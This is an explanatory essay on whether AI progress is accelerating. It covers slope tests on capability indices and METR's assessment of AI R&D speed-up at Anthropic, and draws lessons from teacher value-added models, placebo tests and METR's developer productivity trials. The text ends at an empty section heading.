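Anthropic applied a slope test when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the results, gives Anthropic's estimates for two breakpoints.

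| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The slopes before the breakpoint are almost equal, so nearly all of the difference comes from the slope afterwards. Mythos Preview was the only frontier model after the later breakpoint, and it came out only two months after Opus 4.6. Over that period, an error of 2 points in one model's score changes the slope by about 12 points a year. The ratio of 4.28 therefore mostly measures how far one model's score jumped.

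Later models did not settle whether the jump was the start of a faster trend. By Anthropic's calculation, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a line fitted through the frontier models up to Opus 4.6, while the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above it. Opus 4.7 did not count towards the frontier slope because it was weaker than Mythos Preview. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, did not count either, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model also places it below Mythos Preview. The wiki page *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that Claude Mythos 5 then reached 161.3, the highest score so far, but lay on the long-run trend line. This suggests that Mythos Preview reached its score earlier than the long-run trend predicted, but did not start a faster trend.

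Anthropic's safety policy concerns acceleration caused by AI, which a slope ratio cannot identify because a company can also progress faster by hiring more researchers or buying more computing power. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

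Google DeepMind tracks its models on an internal scale called the General Capability Index. Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. As with Mythos Preview, one model above the trend is weak evidence that the slope has changed. The index also cannot be used to check Google's explanation, so interpreting the score depends heavily on judgement.

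### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough use of a slope test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not use those models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa give the estimates from Anthropic's index.

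| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR said an overall figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising.

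METR offered two explanations for the lower figure with all developers included. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case part of the later rise only corrects that error, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later rise look steeper. However, the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. Outsiders could not have learned this from released models alone.

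Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. METR based this estimate on interviews and internal data as well as benchmarks, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share.

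Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

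The public figures make some acceleration at Anthropic likely, since even the lowest estimate is above 1, but they do not establish a factor of 2. Accepting that factor means relying largely on METR's judgement of evidence that nobody outside the two organisations can examine.

### Equal distances may not mean equal progress

A slope ratio makes sense only on an interval scale, where one point means the same amount of progress everywhere, as a degree Celsius means the same change in temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is no such scale for AI. Benchmark scores are related to capability, but equal gains in score could reflect unequal gains in capability at different parts of the range. Whether a step counts as large also depends on the use. *General capability* contrasts an autopilot, for which the last fraction of a per cent of reliability may be all that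 matters, with scientific breakthroughs, for which any success rate above zero could be transformative.

The logistic formula does not solve this problem. A benchmark score is roughly the share of questions whose difficulty is below the model's ability, so converting scores into ability requires an assumption about how the questions' difficulties are spread. Suppose the best model scores 50% on a benchmark one year, 73% the next and 88% the year after. The table shows the gain in ability between 73% and 88% as a multiple of the gain between 50% and 73%, under four assumptions about the spread of difficulty.

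| Assumed spread of difficulty | Second gain ÷ first gain |
|---|---|
| Even over a fixed range | 0.65 |
| Normal (a bell curve) | 0.92 |
| Logistic | 1.00 |
| Cauchy (a bell curve with many extreme values) | 1.87 |

The same three scores are consistent with progress that slowed down, stayed steady or almost doubled in speed. The averages from a single benchmark give no reason to prefer one row over another.

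Using many benchmarks helps somewhat, because a scale is more convincing if dozens of benchmarks all follow one simple curve than if each needs a special curve. An evaluator could in principle reject an assumed curve that predicts the scores badly. But METR's alternatives mostly fitted about equally well and still gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the data have not narrowed the choice much.

Another reply is that a scale does not have to capture true capability if it predicts something people care about. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line fit on their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85). Over the range they studied, gaining a given number of capability points therefore corresponded to multiplying the time horizon by about the same factor. That gives the points a usable meaning, though it cannot show that going from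 one hour to two is as much progress as going from ten to twenty.

Claims about the order of models are much safer than claims that depend on distances, because stretching the scale changes the distances but not the order. Economic measures and value-added ratings of teachers both depend on distances. In one 2026 economics paper, removing suspect benchmarks left the models' ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but moved a price index by 0.49 log points a year, enough to turn a 50% annual fall in prices into a fall of about 69%. A quality-adjusted price index depends on how much better one model is than another, so a nearly perfect rank correlation does not show that the index is reliable.

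A second economics paper from 2026 links successive versions of the Artificial Analysis index, which can remove an artificial drop like GPT-5.2's in January. However, a new version may also change the gaps between models' scores, and a conversion that smooths the series on average will not show whether those changes reflect skill or the choice of tests.

### Benchmarks chosen with current models in view

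Discarding questions that the best models already solve affects the scale. For example, when Artificial Analysis dropped the solved questions from CritPt, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro grew not only in percentage points but also in logits, from about 0.9 to 1.1, assuming both models would have solved the dropped questions. A fit could correct for this by giving the shorter version a different slope, but only with enough scores on both versions.

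Selecting questions that particular models fail also makes their successors' improvement look larger than it is. If benchmark makers always selected questions this way, the bias might be similar before and after a breakpoint and largely cancel out of the ratio. But if they became stricter around the breakpoint, the change could create an apparent acceleration.

A capability index also depends on which subjects its benchmarks cover. Mathematics and programming problems are easy to grade automatically, so they are convenient for both benchmarks and training reasoning models. An index made mostly of such tasks can accelerate even if progress on work without clear answers does not. For this reason, METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

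Evaluators can test for these effects by refitting the index without the newest benchmarks, without those whose questions were screened using a particular model, or with equal weight for each subject. A benchmark's weight is easy to change by accident. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the fit, even though the questions and answers are the same. They suggest fitting the index to results on individual questions instead, but only average scores are available for many benchmarks.

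### When one number is not enough

Using a single scale also assumes that the same ability drives scores on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but find it a useful approximation. Their fit had an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The capability number therefore explains most of the variation in scores but leaves a substantial part unexplained.

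The unexplained part can look like an acceleration if the mix of benchmarks changes. Suppose the index is a simple average, and models improve by a steady 10 points a year in general reasoning while their yearly gain in coding rises from 10 points to 30.

| | Share of coding benchmarks | Gain in the index | Ratio to the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 10 | |
| Second year, same mix | 20% | 14 | 1.4 |
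| Second year, more coding benchmarks | 50% | 20 | 2.0 |

The coding gains are real in both versions of the second year, but the larger ratio comes partly from the evaluators' choice of tests. This matters for Anthropic's index if it contains a lot of agentic coding. Todd suspects that it does in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, because the index correlates closely with METR's time horizons.

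One alternative is to estimate several abilities instead of one. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI. He used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores along which models differ most. Two components explained most of the variation. The first was close to the general capability in the index. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. A two-dimensional scale could show whether a new Claude model had improved overall or become more specialised.

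With two abilities, however, there is no single slope ratio. Progress may speed up on one and slow down on the other, and combining them requires deciding how much weight to give each.

Another option is to build a separate index for each subject that has enough benchmarks. Epoch's mathematics index, for example, also showed an acceleration. If the indices for several subjects all accelerate at about the same date, a change in the mix of subjects cannot be the cause of the acceleration.

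## What value-added models of teachers show about crediting gains

A capability scale can show that models improved, but not why. To credit a gain to a new training method, harness or tool, the evaluator has to estimate what the scores would have been without it, and nobody can observe those scores.

US school districts faced this problem when they began judging teachers by their pupils' test results. They used value-added models, which credit a teacher or school with the part of a gain that earlier scores do not predict. *Making Value-Added Inferences from Large-Scale Assessments* quotes the National Research Council's definition, under which these models use earlier scores to "adjust for preexisting differences among students". Some districts used the results to set pay and dismiss teachers, so economists, statisticians and eventually a federal court examined the method closely.

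### From gains to teacher effects

The simplest measure of a teacher compares the class's average gain with the average gain of all pupils. Because of regression to the mean, this favours teachers whose pupils start with unusually low scores. Some of those pupils were unlucky on the first test and will do better on the next one whoever teaches them.

A value-added model allows for it with a regression on earlier scores:

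later score = β × earlier score + pupil characteristics + teacher effect + chance

Suppose β is 0.7 and we measure scores from the average. A class that starts 10 points below average should end 7 points below. If it ends only 4 points below, the regression credits the teacher with 3 points, whereas the simple gain is 6.

*Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013) used a model of this kind that also included each pupil's race, gender and language status, and the class's average earlier score, since classmates can affect each other. A teacher's estimated effect was the average amount by which their pupils scored above or below the regression's predictions.

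With one class of pupils, that estimate is noisy, so analysts pull it towards the average of all teachers. This is called shrinkage:

shrunken estimate = raw estimate × variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + variance of error)

If the true effects and the errors have equal variance, the factor is one half, and a raw estimate of +0.20 becomes +0.10. With four years of data, the error variance falls to a quarter, the factor rises to 0.8, and the same raw estimate becomes +0.16. Kane and colleagues worked out the factor from how much teachers' estimates changed from year to year.

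AI evaluators need shrinkage whenever they pick a winner. If they test eight equally good harnesses with a standard error of 2 points each, the top scorer will look about 2.8 points better than it is. Shrinking the eight results towards their average corrects for this.

Shrinkage removes only errors that change from year to year. If a school always gives the same teacher pupils with helpful parents, the advantage is stable, so the formula counts it as part of the teacher's effect. More years of data make the estimate more precise but don't remove this bias.

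### Lord's paradox

Gain scores and regression can disagree even when the data contain no errors of calculation. Frederic Lord, who also argued against strict equity in equating, published the best-known example in 1967. A university wants to know whether its canteen food affects men and women differently, so it weighs the students in September and again in June. With invented figures, the averages might be:

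| | September | June |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 75 kg | 75 kg |
| Women | 60 kg | 60 kg |

One statistician compares the average gains, which are zero for both groups, and concludes that the food affects men and women equally. A second statistician compares men and women who weighed the same in September. Within each sex, students who were 10 kg above their group's average in September are only 8 kg above it in June. Men who weighed 67.5 kg in September were light for men, and average 69 kg in June. Women who weighed 67.5 kg were heavy for women, and average 66 kg in June. The second statistician concludes that the food adds 3 kg more to men than to women.

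Both calculations are correct, but they rely on different assumptions about what would have happened with other food. Comparing gains assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount. The regression assumes that men and women with the same September weight would have had the same June weight. Every student ate in the canteen, so the data cannot show which assumption is right.

Suppose the figures are benchmark scores for two groups of AI systems, and only the stronger group received a new tool between the rounds. Comparing the groups' gains gives an estimated tool effect of zero, while the regression gives an estimate of 3 points. To choose between these estimates, the evaluator has to know why the stronger group got the tool.

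If one developer gave the tool to all its systems, whatever their scores, and the slope of 0.8 comes only from chance errors in round 1, then the 3 points are an artefact. The gain comparison is right in that case, provided that both groups would otherwise have changed equally. But if the evaluator gave the tool to every system that scored above a cut-off in round 1, that group contains more than its share of lucky scores, and its average should have fallen without the tool. It stayed at 75, so the regression is right and the tool helped.

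### Teachers who "affect" the past

The main worry about value-added models is that schools do not assign pupils to teachers at random. Rothstein (2010), in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, tested for this by applying three common value-added models to data from North Carolina to estimate the "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade gains. A fifth-grade teacher cannot change what pupils learned in fourth grade, yet all three models produced large estimates.

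Sorting can explain this result. Suppose a principal puts the pupils who improved most in fourth grade into one class. Some of them were lucky on the fourth-grade test, so they will tend to gain less in fifth grade, and their new teacher will look worse than average.

But the test can also give false positives. *Assessing the "Rothstein Falsification Test"* found that it produces large effects of future teachers even when pupils are randomly assigned to classrooms. Sorting also need not cause bias. If principals group pupils only by their fourth-grade scores, fifth-grade teachers will appear to affect fourth-grade gains, but a regression that controls for those scores can still estimate the teachers' real effects correctly. Rothstein's test is therefore a good way to detect possible sorting, but it doesn't reliably measure how much bias the sorting causes.

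### Random assignment

Researchers can measure the harm directly with an experiment. They calculate each teacher's value-added from ordinary classes, then assign new classes to teachers by lottery and check whether the pupils' scores differ as predicted. The slope is the average real difference in scores for each unit of predicted difference. A slope of 1 means the predictions have no forecast bias, and a slope of 0.8 would mean a forecast bias of 20%.

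Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger ran such an experiment in 2008 with 156 classrooms in Los Angeles and found no sign of bias. But the slopes in these experiments have standard errors of about 0.2 or more, according to Rothstein's *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2017). So a slope close to 1 is compatible with a forecast bias of well over a quarter.

The Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Gates Foundation, repeated the experiment in six districts. Kane and colleagues rated teachers in 2009–10 by combining value-added, pupil surveys and scored videos of lessons, then assigned classes by lottery the next year. Many pupils and teachers did not stay where the lottery had put them, so the pupils' actual teachers differed by only about 30% as much as the assigned ones. The analysis had to correct for this. If the predicted effects of two classes' assigned teachers differed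 by one unit, but those of their actual teachers differed by only 0.3 units, a score difference of 0.3 units would fully match the prediction.

After the correction, each unit of predicted effectiveness raised state test scores by 0.96 units, according to a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run policy experiments. On supplementary tests with more demanding questions, scores rose by only 0.66 units. The ratings did identify better teaching, but about a third of the predicted advantage did not carry over to the supplementary tests.

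Kane and colleagues also warned that predictions that are right on average can be wrong for individual teachers. Some teachers rated in the bottom tenth had classes that gained more than those of higher-rated colleagues. Because the lotteries took place within schools, they could not show whether the ratings were fair for comparing teachers at different schools, although districts used the ratings for that purpose.

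### Teachers who change schools

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, used the arrivals and departures of teachers as a substitute for a lottery. Their data came from a large urban district and included over 18 million test scores from 1989 to 2009. Suppose a school has three fourth-grade teachers, and one with a value-added of +0.2 is replaced by one at −0.1. The grade's average value-added falls by 0.1, so the next cohort's scores should also fall by 0.1 if value-added measures real effects. Because this method compares whole cohorts, it doesn't depend on which pupil got which teacher.

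Scores changed almost exactly as predicted. The estimated forecast bias was 2.6%, with an upper limit of 9.1%. Controlling only for pupils' own earlier scores left a bias of about 5%, while models without earlier scores had a bias of over 40%.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff's second paper, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (2013), found that pupils of teachers with high value-added were more likely to attend college, earned more as adults and were less likely to have children as teenagers. These results are evidence that value-added doesn't measure only skill at test preparation, which was a serious possibility given the score inflation in several states. The paper estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a classroom's lifetime income by about $250,000 in present value. An earlier version, *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers* (2011), estimated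 that having a teacher one standard deviation better for a single grade raised earnings at age 28 by about 1%.

### Rothstein's replication and the reply

Rothstein repeated the teacher-switching analysis in North Carolina and got a slope of 1.030, close to the 0.957 found in New York with the same specification. Rothstein then ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, by replacing the pupils' scores with their scores from the year before, when they had not yet met the teachers. The slope should have been zero, but it was 0.144. Other researchers found the same pattern in New York and Los Angeles.

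So cohorts that got better teachers already seemed to be better prepared. Adjusting for this lowered the slope to 0.889. Rothstein traced much of the problem to classrooms that the original analysis left out because their teachers appeared in only one year of data. Including them gave a slope of 0.904 in North Carolina. Rothstein's preferred estimate was about 0.85, a forecast bias of 15%. Adding more controls to the regressions also shrank the long-term effects by 33% to 80%.

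Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) rejected all three criticisms in their reply, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*. They argued that filling in values for the missing teachers creates its own bias, that the placebo test fails even for valid designs, and that Rothstein's controls distort the long-term estimates. *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles* (Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger, 2014) explained that the placebo test could fail mechanically because a teacher's value-added and the pupils' earlier scores can come from the same tests. If a teacher moves from fourth to fifth grade with the same pupils, a lucky test day in fourth grade raises both numbers.

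Rothstein replied that the placebo test also failed when it used only characteristics such as race and free-lunch eligibility. A lucky test day cannot change those, so I do not think the mechanical explanation accounts for everything. Still, the two sides' slopes are close, between about 0.85 and 1, and both sides find that earlier scores capture most of the sorting that matters.

A slope of 1 would not prove that each teacher's score is fair, either. Suppose that schools tend to give their weaker teachers easier classes, so that true effects and biases have a correlation of −0.3. The forecast bias can then be exactly zero while the variance of the biases is 9% of the variance of the true effects. Errors that help some teachers and hurt others cancel out in the slope, but the individual scores are still wrong. Rothstein's estimates put the variance of the biases at 10% to 35% of the variance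 of the true effects.

### How the test scale enters

Comparing gains between grades requires a vertical scale, and if its units are uneven, teachers get credit for where their pupils start. Suppose one class rises from 50% to 60% on a common set of questions and another rises from 85% to 92%. The first class gains more percentage points (10 against 7), but the second gains more logits (0.71 against 0.41). Which teacher looks better therefore depends on the scale, and whether AI progress appears to be accelerating can depend on it too.

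Joseph Martineau also argued in *Distorting Value Added* (2006) that tests for successive grades measure different mixes of skills, even when they report one score. If the sixth-grade test is mostly algebra, a teacher who helps weak pupils catch up in arithmetic gets little credit for it. Teachers of the strongest pupils similarly get little credit when a test has a ceiling, because their pupils' scores have no room to rise.

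It is less clear how much this matters in practice. For *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Modeling to the Creation of a Vertical Score Scale* (2009), Derek Briggs and Jonathan Weeks built eight defensible vertical scales from the same Colorado data. The choice of scale hardly changed the order of schools, but it did change the precision of the estimates, and therefore how many schools the analysis could confidently distinguish from the average. In *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (2009), Dale Ballou compared standard value-added estimates with a method that uses only the order of pupils' scores, and found that the choice affected teachers' results. Ballou may have found more change because this method drops the assumption of equal units altogether, whereas Briggs and Weeks compared scales from the same family of methods.

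Comparing pupils who started at the same score reduces the problem of a scale's uneven units, because the unevenness then affects both groups alike. This does not help when the groups' scores barely overlap, as with the strongest new AI models and their predecessors.

### Unstable rankings and the Houston case

In its 2014 *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment*, the American Statistical Association warned that the models typically measure correlation, not causation, and that teacher rankings can change substantially with a different model or test. It added that large standard errors make the rankings unstable even in the best conditions. Most studies attributed only 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers. The American Educational Research Association (AERA) later called for research on alternatives in its own statement.

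A teacher's value-added estimate can change considerably from year to year. Daniel McCaffrey and colleagues (2009) found correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 between Florida elementary teachers' estimates in successive years. At a correlation of 0.4, only about 38% of the teachers in the bottom fifth would remain there the next year, and about 7% would move to the top fifth.

Defenders of value-added replied that employers in other fields also use noisy measures, and that baseball players' yearly batting averages are about as unstable. They could also point out that a small share of the variation can matter a great deal. In Chetty and colleagues' data, a teacher one standard deviation above average raised mathematics scores by 0.14 pupil standard deviations. Differences between teachers therefore explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, yet the same teachers affected their pupils' earnings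 years later.

These replies support using the estimates for averages, such as comparing two teacher training programmes, much more strongly than they support using them to dismiss an individual teacher. The American Statistical Association adds that using several years of data reduces chance error but does not correct a model that underrates teachers of a certain kind of class every year. The experiments also took place in districts where little depended on the scores, and teachers may behave differently when their jobs depend on them.

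Houston dismissed teachers partly on the basis of such scores, which the software company SAS calculated with a proprietary method. The teachers' union sued. In May 2017 a federal judge rejected the union's claim that using the scores was irrational, but let the teachers go to trial on the claim that they had no meaningful way to check the scores. Neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score or confirm that the data behind it were correct. The two sides settled that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores that nobody could verify. Outsiders are in a similar position when an AI developer credits its own method for a gain on a private index.

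### Crediting a tool, a harness or a training method

Suppose an AI evaluator knows the exact difficulty of every task. The problems that troubled value-added models would still be there.

People choose where to use a new tool, which can distort estimates of how much it helps. For example, a company's old harness might solve 50% of coding tasks, whether or not they come with automatic tests. A new harness can run the tests, so it solves 60% of the tasks that have them and still 50% of the others. If 90% of the tasks engineers give it have tests, it solves 59% overall and seems to add 9 points. But if only half of all the company's tasks have tests, switching every task to the new harness would add 5 points. Adjusting for difficulty wouldn't correct the estimate, because the old harness solved both kinds of task at the same rate.

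Regression to the mean can look like improvement. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and an 80% chance in the other half. After one attempt at each task, a developer tries a new prompt on the failed tasks, and the model solves 40% of them, up from zero. But four-fifths of the failed tasks come from the hard half and one-fifth from the easy half, so repeating the old prompt would have solved 32%, and the new prompt accounts for only 8 points of the 40-point gain. Rerunning the old prompt on the same tasks would correct for this, but it is better to assign tasks to the two prompts at random before the first attempt.

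Training methods are harder to test in this way because developers can seldom afford to train a large model twice. They may also try a new method on their most promising model, with more computing power and better data. Smaller paired runs, one with the method and one without, can isolate its effect, though the effect may differ at full size. Without such runs, an evaluator can tell that the new model is better but not how much the method contributed.

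The unit of measurement matters for tools as it does for teachers, so a claim that a tool works best for strong models should hold in both percentage points and logits.

### Placebo tests for AI evaluations

Rothstein's idea is easy to apply to AI evaluation. The evaluator repeats the analysis with an outcome that the new tool could not have affected. If an effect still appears, there is a problem with the comparison. An evaluator could use this test when, for example, a company moves some tasks to a new harness between rounds 2 and 3 while the model improves every round.

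| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks moved to the new harness | 42% | 50% | 64% |
| Tasks kept on the old harness | 46% | 50% | 54% |

Both groups scored 50% in round 2 but had different gains before that. Between rounds 1 and 2, when both used the old harness, the moved tasks gained 4 points more than the others. After round 2, they gained 10 points more. If the earlier trend continued, the new harness added about 6 of those points. If the moved tasks' score of 42% in round 1 was just bad luck, the trend would not have continued, and the new harness could have added all 10. More attempts at the round 1 tasks would help show which explanation is right.

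Other placebos use different impossible effects:

| Placebo | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Measure the effect of a search tool on arithmetic problems that need no search | No gain |
| Pretend that the new method arrived one round earlier | No change at the false date |
| Compare two runs of the same harness under different labels | No difference beyond chance |

Marginal Revolution's *Moving on Up* (2025) describes a placebo test from a dispute over whether growing up in a better neighbourhood raises adult earnings. The economist Eshaghnia ran the same statistical models on children's length at birth, which a later move cannot change.

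The teacher disputes also show why a placebo variable should predict the outcome well. Chetty and colleagues had used parents' characteristics and found a slope of 0.004, close to the ideal of zero. Rothstein used earlier test scores, which predict later scores much better, and found a problem. For AI, the previous round's result on the same tasks is usually a better choice than a task's length or topic.

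The placebo outcome should also come from separate runs. If the evaluator uses the same round 2 attempts to choose the tasks and to test the choice, luck in those attempts will affect both, as Bacher-Hicks and colleagues argued happened with teachers. And since Rothstein's original test found "effects" even under random assignment, the evaluator should check how large a placebo effect chance alone can produce. The evaluator can, for example, shuffle the labels "moved" and "kept" among the tasks a thousand times and recalculate the effect each time. A placebo effect of 4 points with the actual labels is worrying if the shuffled effects rarely exceed 2, but not if they often reach 5.

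A placebo test that finds no effect is weak evidence when the sample is small. Researchers also hope for this result, and Dreber, Johannesson and Yang point out in *Selective reporting of placebo tests in top economics journals* that this gives researchers a reason to leave out tests that do find an effect. An evaluator can remove the temptation by listing the placebo tests before seeing any scores and publishing every result.

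## Measuring whether people using AI have improved

When a programmer works with an AI model, either can change between rounds of testing. If the programmer gets better results in autumn than in spring on equally hard work, there are four possible reasons besides chance. The programmer may have learned something that would also help without AI. The model may have improved. The programmer may have become better at working with the model, for example by learning which of its answers to check. Or the programmer may now choose different tasks, such as ones that suit AI.

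| Reason | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| The person learned | The same people without AI in both rounds, on equally hard tasks |
| The model improved | Random assignment of people to the old or new model, on the same tasks in the same round |
| The person works better with the model | The same people with the same model in both rounds, after subtracting what they gained without AI |
| The person chooses other tasks | The same people and model in one round, on set tasks and on tasks they choose |

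Suppose that in spring a group solves 50% of a set of tasks with the old model and 30% of similar tasks without AI. In autumn, the evaluator runs four tests, and the tasks are as hard as they were in spring.

| Autumn test | Share solved |
|---|---|
| Tasks people chose, new model | 75% |
| Set tasks, new model | 68% |
| Set tasks, old model | 58% |
| Set tasks, no AI | 33% |

The choice of tasks accounts for 7 points of the 25-point rise from 50% to 75%, and the new model accounts for 10. The other 8 come from changes in the people. Their scores without AI rose by 3 points, so improvement in their own skills may account for about 3 of the 8, and better use of the model for about 5. This split is less certain than the other figures, because a skill may raise scores by more or less when people have AI help. For example, learning to do something the model already does well adds little to a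 person's score when they use the model.

### METR's trial of early 2025

The best-known trials of AI-assisted work compare the same people with and without AI. For the first of these, Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average (2025: *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

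Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The result applies to experienced developers working on large, familiar projects with the tools of that time, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Developers' forecasts of how long each task would take without AI also served as a measure of difficulty. Before adjustment, the tasks that the coin flip assigned to AI took 34% longer on average, but they also happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts. Adjusting for this reduced the slowdown to 19%. The forecasts were rough but useful, correlating at about 0.6 with the actual times. Developers had to make them before the coin flip, because someone who had lost a day to bad AI suggestions might later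 rate the task as hard, and adjusting for that rating would hide the slowdown that AI caused.

The trial offered little evidence that developers were getting better at using AI. Leaving out up to the first eight AI-assisted tasks from each developer made no clear difference. Tasks done by developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to go about 25% faster with AI, but one developer did all of those tasks. After publication, a second developer reported over 100 hours of experience before the trial, and adding that developer's tasks reduced the estimated speedup to about zero.

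Becker and colleagues also warn that people who rely on AI may become worse at working without it. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes with or without AI in round 1. In round 2, it still takes 100 minutes with AI but 125 without it. AI then appears to save 20% of the time, even though nobody works faster than before. Evaluators should therefore report both times as well as the ratio between them.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

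METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and over 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's estimates but calls them an unreliable signal.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
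| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. The change from +19% to −18% is harder to attribute to chance, since it is about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. But six of the original developers did not return, and those who did may have submitted different kinds of tasks.

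METR (2026) considers this kind of selection the main problem. In its surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part for the same reason. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

The coin flip could not correct for this, because developers chose which tasks to submit before the flip. In the following example, a developer has equal amounts of two kinds of work, measured by the hours each would take without AI. The developer submits all the tasks in round 1 and only the routine ones in round 2.

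| | Time saved on routine tasks | Time saved on tasks that suit AI | True saving | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Round 2 | 10% | 60% | 35% | 10% |

The true benefit of AI nearly triples, but the measured benefit falls. If the developer held back only half of the tasks that suit AI in round 2, the measured saving would be about 27%, which would show growth but understate it.

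This selection may already have affected the first trial to some extent. A participant's post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Comparing the two trials therefore requires knowing how much the selection increased, and METR has no direct measure of that.

Recording time was also difficult in the second trial. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Others were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the slowest of these tasks, work without AI looks quicker than it is. Some developers also reported that the quality of their work differed with AI, which could bias the estimate either way. METR thinks the trial probably understates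 the benefit, a conclusion that follows fairly directly from which tasks are missing. It also thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but this relies mostly on conversations with participants.

### What the submitted tasks can reveal

If developers held back the tasks on which AI helps most, AI should also help more on the submitted tasks where they expected a large benefit. TFD (2026) checked this with METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The time saving was 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected to finish at least an hour sooner with AI, and 5% on the rest.

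This fits METR's explanation, but the evidence is weak. TFD gives no intervals and uses a one-hour cut-off, chosen partly because it produced a larger difference. The cut-off also separates long tasks from short ones, since nobody can save an hour on a 40-minute task.

TFD then let the effect vary between developers and found a saving of 25% for the developer who benefited most. It also estimated the overall saving if half the tasks and half the developers were missing from the data, and if AI helped with these about as much as in the most favourable cases observed. The result was about 20%, which TFD presents as a rough estimate that leans high.

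Even so, the estimate could be too low, because the missing tasks may be unlike any in the data. One developer told METR that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. If such tasks made up a quarter of a developer's work, measured in hours without AI, and AI saved 6% of the time on the rest, the overall saving would be 27%. But a developer without AI might never have spent twenty hours on such a task, in which case AI would not really have saved them eighteen hours.

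### When people switch to other tasks

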